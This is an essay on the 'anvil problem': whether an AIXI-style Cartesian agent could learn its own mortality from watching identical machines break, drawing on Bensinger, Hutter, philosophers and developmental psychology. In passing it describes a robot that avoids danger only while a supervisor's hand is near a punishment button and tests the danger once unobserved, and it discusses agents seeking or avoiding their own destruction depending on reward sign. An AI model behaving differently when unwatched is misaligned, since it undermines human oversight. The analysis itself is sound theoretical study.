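# Learning one's own mortality from watching other physical systems break

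## The separated agent and the question of its own destruction

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a Cartesian agent is a reasoner that models the world as something outside itself, connected to it only by a stream of inputs and a stream of outputs. It is named after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that act on each other. Much of the mathematics of ideal learning machines describes agents of this kind, and since 2008 critics have argued that such an agent could never discover that it can die. In their standard example, a Cartesian agent controls a robot with a camera and an arm. The robot has watched falling anvils crush other robots, but nothing has ever fallen on its own casing, and it is about to drop an anvil there to see what happens.

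A person in that position would put the anvil down. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) gives the usual explanation that people see others die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about all similar beings, including themselves. Whether a Cartesian agent could reach the same conclusion from the same observations depends on what it is able to believe, which depends on how the model of agent and world works.

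### Two machines taking turns

The standard version of the model comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who introduced an ideal agent called AIXI in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides time into cycles. In each cycle, the agent first outputs an action chosen by its policy, a rule that takes the whole history so far and returns the next action. The environment then responds with a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much total reward as it can.

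Hutter represents the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter calls these tapes "mutually inaccessible".

A toy example of Bensinger's shows how learning works in this set-up. An agent, Alice, and its environment, Everett, each write a single bit per turn, 0 or 1. Alice assigns 25% probability to each of four hypotheses about Everett: it always writes 0, it always writes 1, it copies Alice's bit, or it flips Alice's bit. Alice writes 1, and Everett responds with 1. This rules out "always 0" and "flip", which both predicted a 0, and the other two hypotheses rise to 50% each. If Alice's goal is to read 1s, it will now write 1 forever, because both remaining hypotheses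 predict a 1 in response. Alice will never learn which one is true, because it could only tell them apart by writing a 0, and if Everett is a copier, Alice would then read a 0.

All four hypotheses are about which bit Everett sends back. A designer could add more, up to every program a computer can run, and Alice would then do well against many more kinds of Everett. But none of these hypotheses would include Everett erasing Alice's work tape or crushing Alice.

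### The Solomonoff prior, AIXI and AIXItl

Equal starting odds work for four hypotheses. They do not work for infinitely many, since equal shares of an infinite list would all be zero. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff's solution, from 1964, was to weight programs by their length. On the Solomonoff prior, the probability that a sequence of data begins with the string $x$ is, up to a constant factor,

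$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. As with Alice, learning eliminates programs whose output contradicts the data and redistributes the probability among the rest. Some programs stop producing output partway, so the probabilities of all possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed interpreting this shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

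Solomonoff's predictor only watches, while AIXI also acts. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and put out percepts, and it chooses its action in cycle $t$ by the rule

$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the combined weight of all programs that output exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. These sequences include the past, so programs that fail to reproduce it get no weight. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until cycle $m$, the horizon. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the horizon, averaging over possible percepts and taking the best available action at each step. Hutter saw strong arguments that the result is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".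 No computer can run it, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce a given output.

Hutter therefore also defined AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per cycle, and which searches through formal proofs to pick the best of them to follow. Its computing time per cycle is of the order

$$t\cdot 2^{\,l}$$

For programs of 1,000 bits, AIXItl would need more than $10^{300}$ steps, so it is computable in the sense that it could be built in a large enough universe. Nobody has run AIXI or AIXItl, and the dispute over the anvil problem is about what their definitions imply.

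### What makes the agent Cartesian

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its actions respond to what it perceives, but its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is running the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that sit inside their own world, makes a similar comparison. Its character Alexei plays a video game but does not exist anywhere in it, so he never has to wonder whether he will change or what he consists of. The survey's other character, Emmy, plays real life. She is part of the environment she is trying to steer and is made of the same kind of stuff.

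Any real robot is in Emmy's position, but one that runs on AIXI or something like it reasons as though it were in Alexei's.

In the two-tape model, the world can affect the agent only by sending it bits. It cannot edit the work tape, rewrite the policy, or keep the agent from taking its next turn. A falling anvil does these things to a real machine while sending it hardly any bits.

The formula for AIXI has the same separation. Each "max" over a later action represents a choice the agent expects to make at that cycle, by the same rule it uses now. Fox's wiki entry on the dispute, *Anvil Problem*, locates the problem here, because by definition the agent will keep picking the reward-maximising action until the horizon, even when the destruction of its hardware is predictable. Bensinger reasonably rejects the idea that the horizon is itself a kind of death, even though nothing after cycle $m$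 affects the agent's choices, because the programmer sets the horizon in advance while an accident can happen at any time.

"Cartesian" describes the routes by which the world can affect an agent, not whether the agent believes itself immortal. An agent could believe that percepts are its only contact with the world and that they will stop on a particular day. If the definition included a belief in immortality, there would be no need to investigate whether Cartesian agents hold one.

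### The anvil problem

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the problem in a blog comment of 15 March 2008, which Fox quotes. He wrote that both AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity, because neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computations. The curiosity comes from maximising long-run reward. Such an agent will give up some reward now for information that might lead to more later, and if it has no hypothesis in which the anvil ends its computations, it will tend to treat dropping the anvil as an experiment that risks little reward.

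Bensinger's essay, which presents Yudkowsky's views as well as his own, is the fullest statement of the case. It is a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who keeps proposing repairs. Xia first suggests that the agent lacks data about itself, which better sensors would provide. Bensinger answers that it instead lacks a type of hypothesis. He says that what AIXI would expect to experience just after the blow depends on its past. An agent that has spent its life in a laboratory will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. One that has noticed that grit on the lens spoils the picture might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. Bensinger proposes giving agents bridge hypotheses, revisable beliefs about how their experiences correspond to physical states.

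Hutter co-wrote the paper that calls AIXI a dualist, but he is the main dissenter about what follows from that label. Cole Wyeth, his co-author, summarised his view in a comment under Bensinger's essay, saying that the anvil problem will not matter in practice because an agent with a camera will watch itself act. It will see its hand holding the pen, read what the hand has written, and build a model of its hardware from many such observations. Hutter has also noted that historically, people who believed in immaterial souls mostly managed to look after their bodies.

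In Wyeth's summary, the agent's self-model would cover its hardware "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits". This exception is awkward because the anvil would crush that part. But it does not refute Hutter's position, since he needs only that the agent behave sensibly around anvils, and Bensinger is asking for more than that.

### Three meanings of "learning that one can die"

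Some of the disagreement comes from treating three different achievements as one. The first is predicting that this particular machine, the one with the camera and the arm, will be flattened. The second is predicting that one's own percepts, or one's own influence on the world, will then cease. The third is choosing not to let it happen.

Nobody disputes that a Cartesian agent can foresee damage to its own hardware. AIXI treats its own casing as one more object in its environment, and it is extremely good at predicting what objects will do. It could learn about the casing from its shadow, a mirror or its own blueprints. Bensinger's Xia imagines a scanner that reports the state of each of the agent's transistors as a 0 or a 1, and Bensinger grants that the agent would predict these readings correctly. Watching anvils crush other robots plainly helps with this kind of prediction, because it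 shows what an anvil does to a thin metal casing like the agent's own.

An agent that expects its own end is predicting something about its own stream of inputs and outputs. Martin and colleagues define death as the point after which an agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. A robot can predict in detail how its casing will be wrecked without predicting what its next percept will be, or whether there will be one. One of Bensinger's readers imagined an AIXI that finds a computer whose outputs always match its own. Bensinger replied that AIXI would learn how the computer works and how to improve it, but would go on treating it as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. Someone who breaks a shovel expects to still be there afterwards. Watching an identical robot be destroyed does not obviously help either, because the watcher's own percepts continue throughout.

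Percepts and influence can also end separately. A robot with a burnt-out motor can still see the room. The same reader argued that AIXI would at least expect to lose its influence if its computer broke, and that this would be reason enough to be careful with the machine. If that is right, an agent might protect its hardware without ever considering that its experience could stop.

An agent that expects its own destruction will not necessarily avoid it. Martin and colleagues proved this for an agent that knows its true environment, including the true probability of death after each action. Such an agent tries to stay alive if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but seeks death if they lie between −1 and 0, because a dead agent receives no reward, which counts as zero. For example, if an agent has ten cycles left and can earn 0.5 in each, living is worth 5 and being destroyed by the anvil is worth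 0, so it leaves the anvil alone. If every reward is reduced by 1, living is worth −5 and destruction is still worth 0, so the agent lets the anvil fall. Its beliefs about what the anvil will do are the same in both cases. The result is striking because adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to how such agents behave.

A robot can also learn to avoid danger without expecting its own end. Xia suggests that a human supervisor could hold a punishment button and press it whenever the robot begins to lift the anvil over itself. The robot would soon keep away from anvils, and an onlooker might well conclude that it had understood the danger. Bensinger points out that the robot would instead notice that punishment comes when a hand is near the button, suspect that there will be none when the hand is gone, and test the idea at the first opportunity. A robot that expected the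 anvil to end its percepts would have a reason to avoid it even when unsupervised, provided that its rewards were positive.

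## How people come to know that they can die

The usual explanation for why people put the anvil down is that they have seen what happens to others. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Creatures of a certain kind stop when something damages them badly.
2. I am a creature of that kind.
3. What stops in them is what my own thinking depends on.
4. So damage can stop me too.

Watching others die is little more than the first step toward learning that one can die. A farmer who has killed a thousand chickens knows that chickens die, but may never have concluded that farmers do too. To draw that conclusion, the farmer has to see himself or herself as another animal of the relevant kind.

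Even people who class themselves correctly can expect to survive. Bensinger mentions dualists who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind, yet think that destroying the whole brain lets the mind escape to a better place. They have the same evidence as everyone else but extrapolate from it differently. Someone who sees that a damaged brain thinks badly might conclude that a destroyed brain does not think at all, or that the brain was only obstructing the mind.

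### One mind among many

Bensinger illustrates his version of the inference with a hallucinogen he has never taken. To predict what it would do to him, he can study its effects on people, mice or computer simulations of brains, and model how such systems respond. He already has some beliefs about which of his brain states go with which of his experiences. Because he thinks he resembles these other creatures, he can use those beliefs to infer what they experience on the drug, and from that what he would experience. He can reason about death and brain damage in the same way because he thinks of himself as "one mind among many". He argues that AIXI cannot think of itself this way.

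This round trip is harder for death than for drugs. Bensinger can check his guesses about a hallucinogen's effects on experience against what people who have taken it describe, but he can't get descriptions from the dead. He has to extrapolate to a brain that has stopped for good from cases that come close, such as a stroke that takes away someone's speech. Anyone who has woken from a general anaesthetic to find that three hours have passed also has evidence from their own life that a change in the body can interrupt experience.

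An essay from the same series, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, describes how people found out which part of them does the thinking. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. Later investigators opened the heads of people who looked like them, put the brains under a microscope and saw a fine mesh of connected blobs. They guessed that the mesh processes information, and that they themselves were the same kind of organ inside their own heads. They could infer this without seeing their own brains because their heads resembled the ones they had opened, and because they had already learned to trust microscopes with other small things.

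The discovery that thought depends on the brain is a good example of learning about oneself from other bodies, but it came far too late to explain how people know they can die. Aristotle was wrong about what the brain does, yet he had no doubt that humans are mortal. The third step of the inference does not require knowledge of anatomy. Someone who thinks that life and thought depend on the heart, the blood or the breath will still conclude, as a neurologist would, that a falling anvil could kill them.

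### Whether someone alone on Earth would know

John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843) is a classic statement of the view that people learn of their mortality from individual cases. Mill asks how we know that all men are mortal, and answers, "Of course from observation." His example is the Duke of Wellington, who was still alive when the book came out. The only evidence that the Duke would die was that John, Thomas and many others had died. Logic textbooks first infer that all men are mortal, and then that the Duke is, but Mill thinks the general statement adds nothing to the proof because it rests on the same deaths. He points out that a child who has burned its fingers keeps them out of the candle without ever having thought "fire burns", and that a burned dog does the same.

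If Mill is right, the inference needs no special powers of abstraction, and a learning machine should be able to make it easily. But the Duke is a third party, whom Mill could observe from the outside as he had observed John and Thomas. My own case doesn't resemble theirs in the same way, because I saw John's death and mine would be the end of my seeing anything. The example of the burned child doesn't help either, because the child has felt the flame before, while nobody wondering about their own death has already died.

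Voltaire reportedly wrote that humans are the only species that knows it must die, and that they know it only from experience. A child brought up alone on a desert island would therefore suspect it no more than a cat or a plant does. He thought animals were lucky not to know, observing that "they die without having any notion of death" (quoted in Oxford University Press, 2018).

The German philosopher Max Scheler imagined a similar solitary person and came to the opposite conclusion. In papers written between 1911 and 1916, which he never published, he held that a man who was the only living thing on Earth, and had never seen anything turn into a corpse, would still somehow know that death was coming. Rodríguez Duplá (2019), in *La fenomenología del morir en Max Scheler*, defends him, starting from the fact that induction only gives probabilities, while people are certain that they will die.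 One could answer that people are surer of most things than their evidence strictly allows, and are equally certain that the sun will rise tomorrow. Rodríguez Duplá replies that people who have learned from David Hume that no number of past cases can establish a universal law remain convinced of their own death. That is true, but they also remain convinced that the sun will rise, and nobody attributes that conviction to an inner intuition.

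Scheler thought that our certainty of death comes from how we experience time. In his account, a living creature has an immediate sense of its past, present and future at every moment, and feels the past growing as the future shrinks. Life therefore feels like a gradual using-up of possibilities, with death as the point where none are left. Older people can notice the change by comparing distant periods of their lives, but Scheler believed it was present at every instant, too slow to see clearly. If we lost this feeling, he suggested, our conduct and our attitude to the future would change almost beyond recognition. Rodríguez Duplá adds that nothing would be urgent, because any missed opportunity would come round again.

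People live as though their time were limited, but this does not show that the sense of a limit came from within, since someone who had learned about death at funerals would feel the same urgency. Scheler also asked how a person who notices only physical decline could know that it would not go on indefinitely at the same rate. The same question applies to his own theory, because a person's future could keep shrinking without ever ending, for example by halving every year.

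Paul Ludwig Landsberg, Scheler's pupil and friend, objected in 1936 that Scheler had described ageing instead of death. Accidents and infections kill people who still had most of their lives ahead of them. People know that they must die one day, and also that they could die at any moment. They need the second piece of knowledge to recognise the danger of something like a falling anvil, and they could not get it from a sense of gradual ageing. Landsberg thought it came from seeing someone close to us die. The body is still there, but the person will never speak to us again, and because the relationship was part of who we are, we lose part of ourselves too. He denied that we learn this by generalising from many cases. A single death can be enough, because the person who dies stands for everybody.

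Landsberg agrees with Bensinger that we learn about our own mortality from what happens to others, but he thinks this depends on loving them, whereas Bensinger thinks it depends on being similar to them. If Landsberg were right, a robot that didn't love the robots around it could watch any number of them being crushed, even identical ones, without learning that it could be destroyed too.

Schumacher (2012), in *Inductive Knowledge of Death and Jean-Paul Sartre*, presents Sartre as the first well-known philosopher to develop a concept of death in contrast to Martin Heidegger's, which makes a relation to one's own death part of the structure of human existence. Schumacher follows Sartre in treating knowledge of our own mortality as inductive: we see or read about people dying, nobody escapes, and so we infer that we will die too. A review of his book *Death and Mortality in Contemporary Philosophy*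 in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this sensible and suggests that teenagers are evidence against the opposing view.

Rodríguez Duplá ends with a compromise. On Scheler's theory, animals also dimly feel life running down, yet they do not know that they will die, so the feeling cannot be enough to give this knowledge. Other people's deaths show only that one's own death is probable. On the compromise view, a child believes the astonishing news that it too will die because the news puts into words something the child had already dimly felt.

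A machine with no such feeling would have only the probability, but that would be enough for avoiding anvils. A robot that gave itself even a one-in-ten chance of being crushed would have a good reason to leave the anvil where it was. The dispute over certainty therefore doesn't need to be settled. The robot would still need some way to infer from other machines breaking that it could break too, and Mill's argument takes that step for granted.

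### What children believe, and when

Philosophers made this argument largely without evidence from children, which psychologists have collected. In *Children's Understanding of Death* (1984), Mark Speece and Sandor Brent reviewed the research and separated three things that a child has to grasp: that the dead cannot come back to life, that a dead body no longer does anything a living one does, and that everything alive dies. They found that most healthy children in modern urban societies come to understand all three between the ages of five and seven. Younger children often accept that people die but have not yet inferred that everyone will, and they make exceptions, for instance for their own families or themselves.

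Such studies cannot easily show how much the children worked out for themselves. As Rodríguez Duplá points out, adults tell children that they too will die, often when somebody close to the family has just died. Bensinger's account leaves this out. A child who hears "everyone dies, and one day you will too" does not have to decide whether it belongs to the same class as its grandmother, because the adult has already said that it does.

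Understanding how bodies work also seems to help. In *Learning About Life and Death in Early Childhood* (2003), Virginia Slaughter and Michelle Lyons taught preschool children how the parts of the body keep a person alive, and the children's understanding of death improved. A child who has seen that a bird has stopped moving has more reason to expect the same of anything with a heart, including itself, if it also knows that hearts pump blood and that people need this to live.

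People have much more trouble with step three. In *The Natural Emergence of Reasoning About the Afterlife as a Developmental Regularity* (2004), Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund staged a puppet show in which an alligator eats a mouse, then asked the audience about the dead mouse. In their first experiment, even four- to six-year-olds said that its bodily processes had stopped, though six- to eight-year-olds said so more consistently. In the second, they asked children aged four to twelve about the mouse's mind. The youngest were as likely to say that it was still hungry or thirsty as that it still had thoughts, while the oldest were more likely to say that it still had thoughts than that it was still hungry. In a third experiment, older children and adults tended to say that the mouse still had knowledge, emotions and desires.

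Many of these people accepted that the mouse's body no longer worked but did not conclude that its mind had stopped. A puppet show may not be an ideal way to study beliefs about death, since stories can include ghosts, and the answers do depend on the setting. In *Children's Acceptance of Conflicting Testimony*, Paul Harris and Marta Giménez (2005) told Spanish children aged seven and eleven about the death of a grandparent, in one version with a doctor and in another with a priest. The children were more willing to say that the dead person's mind and body still worked after hearing the version with the priest. A child can apparently hold both the idea that death ends these functions and the idea that they continue, and use whichever fits the setting.

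Adults who readily say that they are going to die may also fail to connect death with themselves at a more basic level. *Prediction-Based Neural Mechanisms for Shielding the Self from Existential Threat*, by Yair Dor-Ziderman, Antoine Lutz and Abraham Goldstein (2019), tested this in 24 people using magnetoencephalography, which measures the faint magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants looked at faces on a screen with words above them, some related to death. When the same face appears several times and a different one follows, the brain normally produces a small surprise signal. This signal disappeared when death words accompanied the participant's own face. The researchers concluded that the brain resists linking death to the self and assigns it to other people.

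In *Training the Embodied Self in Its Impermanence* (2025), Dor-Ziderman and colleagues repeated the task with 38 experienced meditators. The meditators' brains did respond to the pairing of death and self, in a pattern that the researchers interpreted as acceptance and as support for the idea that training can change the resistance. The study could not settle whether meditation had made the difference, because people who are comfortable with the thought of death may be more inclined to take up meditation. A fraction of a second of surprise at a face is also very different from a belief about one's future. Still, the results fit poorly with Bensinger's statement that he sees others die and "immediately" draws conclusions about himself.

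### Souls, cliffs and pain

People manage well enough despite this. Hutter defends AIXI partly by pointing out that people who believed in souls still walked carefully along cliffs. A reader of Bensinger's essay similarly said that an AIXI that cannot believe its inputs will ever stop is in the same position as the vast majority of humans. Another reader had claimed that people grasp death no more deeply than AIXI does. Bensinger answered that adults would then routinely drop anvils on their heads, which assumes that a grasp of death is what stops them.

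Hutter's critics have suggested that pain stopped people who believed in souls from destroying their bodies. They did not need a theory of death to stay out of the fire, because burns hurt. Their beliefs may even have encouraged them to die. If baptism washes away all sins, the surest way into heaven is to die soon afterwards, before committing any more. One critic suggests that this is why early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin.

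People born unable to feel pain show what happens without it. James Cox and colleagues (2006) described several in *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain*. The first person they heard of was a ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers could examine him. They then studied six others with the same condition. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed at the time.

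Going by the ages in Speece and Brent, the boy had probably known for years that he would die one day. If so, the knowledge did not keep him off the roof. One case cannot prove much, and he may have misjudged the height. His own history would also have misled him, because he had spent years doing things that leave other people screaming and had come away feeling fine. Other people's accidents may therefore have seemed a poor guide to his own. The older members of the group had learned from watching others which events were supposed to hurt, and would act as if in pain after a football tackle, though they still felt none.

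Pain does not fully explain why people avoid danger, because they also avoid cliffs without ever having fallen off one. In *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk placed 36 babies, aged between six and fourteen months, on a board in the middle of a large sheet of glass. A patterned surface lay directly under the glass on one side and well below it on the other, creating an apparent drop. Of the 27 babies who left the board, only three crawled out over the apparent drop. Babies of that age have no idea of death, and few have had a serious fall. Later researchers found that this caution depends partly on how much crawling a baby has done, so it may not be inborn, but it still appears years before any reasoning about mortality.

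This weakens Hutter's comparison. The soul-believer who walks carefully along a cliff has had help from pain, an early wariness of heights and other people, none of which is part of AIXI's definition. The case shows that a creature can survive with a false theory of its own mind if something else protects its body. One of Bensinger's readers remarked that their own children would have been maimed or killed long ago by anvil-type mistakes if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed, and conceded that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started with no conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

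A designer could give a robot some of the same help by putting sensors in its casing that lower its reward when they register damage. Like pain in a baby, this would work before the robot understood the signal. It would work best for dangers that come in small doses. A robot can learn about heat from a slightly hot stove, but Bensinger points out that some dangers give no warning in experience until it is too late. He grants that designers could punish a robot for going anywhere near a cliff if its job were to cure cancer. But a robot that rescues mountain climbers would have to work at the edge, where one wrong movement could destroy it and no earlier punishment would have taught it exactly which movement to avoid. A human rescuer can at least draw on what happened to other people who slipped.

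## What watching an identical machine break can teach

In learning about its own mortality, a robot that watches anvils fall on other robots has an advantage over a child at a funeral, because engineers can build the other robots to exactly the same design, leaving no doubt about how closely they resemble the one watching. If an agent can learn about its own destruction from anything outside itself, it should be able to learn from identical machines.

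Bensinger denies that twins would help AIXI. He writes that two physically identical agents of this type "could never fully understand each other", and that neither could draw direct inferences from its twin's computations to its own. He published the essay on the forum LessWrong in March 2014, and readers disputed his view in the comments.

### The exchange over twins

The commenter matheist, who found most of the essay convincing, asked why two identical agents could not recognise each other at least to some extent. Matheist suggested that the designer could give each agent a camera, put it in front of a mirror, let it wiggle its arms, and make a smiley face light up on it whenever it received a reward. Each agent could then learn from its reflection what being rewarded looks like from the outside, and so know what the smiley face meant when it met its twin. Matheist added that plenty of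 people believe they are Cartesian and still generalise from others.

Another commenter, cromulented, replied that this would not stop AIXI from believing it is immortal. If agent A watches an anvil destroy its twin B, A's own input does not stop, and what it sees is one more input, "no different in kind than any other". If the two are AIXItl machines, neither can fit a full model of an AIXItl among its hypotheses. Cromulented thought that people might be able to stop believing they are Cartesian, but that AIXI's structure prevents it from ever doing so.

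In response, matheist proposed a stronger version. Several AIXItl machines share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each has a jack for reading the others' observations and rewards. After some years, one of them might find that the shortest programs that reproduce both its view of the other machines and its own inputs compute all the machines in the same way. Someone then drops an anvil on one machine, and the others plug into it and read garbage. An AIXItl could reason that if it works as the others do, an anvil would turn its own observations and rewards into garbage too, so it should avoid anvils. Nobody in the thread answered this version.

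The jack matters more than the cameras and mirrors because it gives A a record of B's inputs before and after the anvil, in the same format as A's own. A camera only shows A that B's casing flattens. A weakness of the proposal is that garbage is still input, so a machine that expects garbage after the anvil still expects to receive percepts. It might learn to avoid anvils without ever predicting that its percepts would end.

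A receives B's destruction as an input, which is how AIXI learns everything. AIXI uses past inputs to decide between programs that predict future ones, and an input can favour a program that predicts what would end A's stream even if that input doesn't end it. One program has to account for everything A receives, including the readings from the jack. It could do so by simulating a room full of machines that all obey the same rules and passing on the inputs of one of them. If such a program has enough weight, what happens to B will affect what A expects for itself.

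### The agent missing from its own hypotheses

Bensinger thinks this cannot work because neither AIXI nor AIXItl belongs to its own hypothesis class, the set of explanations to which it gives nonzero probability. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it is made of what *Embedded Agency* calls "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the world it models. AIXItl is computable, but it needs far more steps per cycle than the limit $t$ it sets for its hypotheses.

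The obstacle in this second gap is time, although Bensinger describes it as size. The text of the AIXItl program is fairly short, because it only has to describe a search and state its limits, so a hypothesis of 1,000 bits or a little more might have room for it. But no hypothesis would have nearly enough time to simulate the twin faithfully.

This matters for an agent that shares a room with a working twin. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment, but an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable, so the proof does not cover it. Wyeth and Hutter call a case "unrealizable" when a process outside the hypothesis class generates the history, and they point out that AIXI's own actions come from such a process. A twin's actions would too. A may therefore never be able to predict exactly what B will do next, and in that sense Bensinger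 is right that the two could not fully understand each other.

The inference about anvils needs only a rule such as "when an anvil crushes a machine of this build, its inputs stop making sense", which leaves out what the machine was computing at the time. A crushed twin is far easier to predict than a working one, because it does nothing. Similarly, a person can predict what a hammer blow will do to a chess computer without knowing what move it will play next.

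Bensinger's Xia similarly argues that a small program can contain generalisations about programs larger than itself, just as a brain can think about a galaxy without having a galaxy's computing power. A commenter, Houshalter, suggested that the agent could look for programs that predict its data instead of ones that recreate it exactly. A later reader replied that no agent, human or otherwise, can emulate itself perfectly, and that an approximate self-model would be enough. One of the AIXI researchers who commented on a draft of the essay also expected AIXI to form increasingly accurate approximations of itself.

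Bensinger partly concedes this in his replies. He told the commenter Cyan that AIXI's hypothesis class does include experts on AIXI, who could advise it on how to behave as though it were part of the world. He wrote that in their case "the problem isn't that the hypotheses are missing" but that they seem unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability. This differs from the objection about size, because evidence can make an improbable hypothesis probable but can't raise the probability of one the agent lacks.

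Bensinger still thinks that AIXI lacks any native way to represent itself as "me". He says it can consider every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one, meaning a hypothesis about which thing in the world it is. Adding the twin to the hypothesis class would not change this. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to construct a class of environments rich enough to contain its own Bayesian agents, but those environments still treat the agent's actions as given from outside. Such an agent could model its twin completely and still have no hypothesis about which machine in the room it was.

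Standard agents miss evidence about what a copy of themselves will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) compares them with agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Its main example is a game in which two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. A standard agent treats the two choices as unconnected, so it defects. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too.

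This result fits well with Bensinger's claim that AIXI cannot reason from its twin's computations to its own. But an anvil has the same effect on a machine whether the machine would have cooperated or defected. Its effect on A's inputs is a matter of percepts, and AIXI has hypotheses about percepts.

### What ten broken twins are worth

An agent that considers the right hypothesis may still not come to believe it, no matter how many identical machines it watches break. A simple example with invented numbers shows why.

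Suppose the agent is considering two hypotheses about what happens when an anvil crushes a machine of its build. Under the first, a shared law, the machine's stream of percepts stops with the same fixed probability $\theta$ whether the machine is the agent or one of its twins. Under the second, an exemption, the twins follow that rule but the agent's own stream never stops. The agent does not know $\theta$ and initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

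Anvils then crush $n$ twins, and all $n$ streams stop. The probability that the next machine under the rule will stop as well is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{\,n+1}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{\,n}\,d\theta}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that an anvil will break a twin as 1/2 before any twin has broken and 11/12 after ten have. The same probability applies to the agent if it shares the twins' law, but its own chance of stopping is zero if it is exempt. If the agent gives the shared law a weight of 0.2, its overall estimate that an anvil would stop its own stream is 0.2 times the probability for a twin.

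| Twins crushed, all of which stopped | Chance that the next twin stops | Agent's estimate for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.198 |

The estimate for the agent itself can never pass 0.20, because the weight on the shared law does not move. Both hypotheses give the same probability, $1/(n+1)$, to seeing $n$ twins out of $n$ stop. Bayes' theorem then gives a new weight of

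$$\frac{0.2\times\frac{1}{n+1}}{0.2\times\frac{1}{n+1}+0.8\times\frac{1}{n+1}}=0.2$$

The small rise from 0.10 to 0.18 comes entirely from learning how deadly anvils are to twins. The agent learns nothing about whether the rule for twins applies to itself, just as killing a thousand chickens teaches a farmer nothing about farmers. This supports cromulented's conclusion better than cromulented's own argument does. The commenter TruePath wrote that an agent trying to understand its own workings might have to "experiment on others and assume we are similar". In this example the agent does have to assume the similarity, because the experiments provide no evidence for it.

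An estimate of 0.18 is still high enough to keep the agent away from anvils, but the limit becomes serious if the agent starts with almost no belief in the shared law. If it gave that law a starting weight of one in a million, its estimate would stay below one in a million even if it watched every twin in the world break. The weight AIXI would give the shared law depends on whether the program with that law is shorter than the one with the exemption, which is disputed.

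### Evidence that does move the weight

To change the weight, the agent needs an observation that the two hypotheses predict differently. Both make the same predictions about the twins, so the observation has to involve the agent's own stream.

The jack could supply evidence for the shared law. Suppose the power dips while the agent is reading a twin's inputs, and the twin's camera images and the agent's own blur in the same distinctive pattern at the same moment. Such a match might be 90% likely if the same kind of hardware produces both streams, as the shared law implies, but only 30% likely if the agent's percepts come from a separate source that physical damage cannot reach. The match is then three times as likely under the shared law, so the odds on that law rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.43. A second, independent match of the same strength would raise the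 weight to 0.69.

After one match, the ten broken twins also become stronger evidence. The agent's estimate of the probability that an anvil would stop its own stream rises from 0.18 to about 0.39 (0.43 × 11/12).

Mild damage could provide the same kind of evidence. Xia suggests that engineers could put the agent through many barely safe changes to its hardware, such as using a magnet on one of its fuses and letting it notice that its right arm has slowed down. If they first did this to a twin and the agent then felt the same effect itself, it would have more evidence that the same law governs both machines. Bensinger objects that such lessons would work poorly for memory damage, because the agent might forget the experiment. Its twins could keep a record of what it had forgotten. TruePath notes that a machine also cannot cleanly test every theory about its own memory circuits, because merely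 intending to run the test changes their contents. It could test a twin's circuits without disturbing them in this way.

None of these experiments can distinguish the shared law from a rival hypothesis in which the agent's stream obeys that law until the agent's hardware is completely destroyed, and then continues. Some dualists believe something similar, that partial brain damage impairs the mind but total destruction frees it. Their view predicts the blurred images exactly as well as the shared law does.

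Suppose the agent had divided its 0.8 between the two rivals, with 0.6 for the separate source and 0.2 for this late exception. After the first match, the three hypotheses would be level:

- shared law: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- separate source: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- late exception: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

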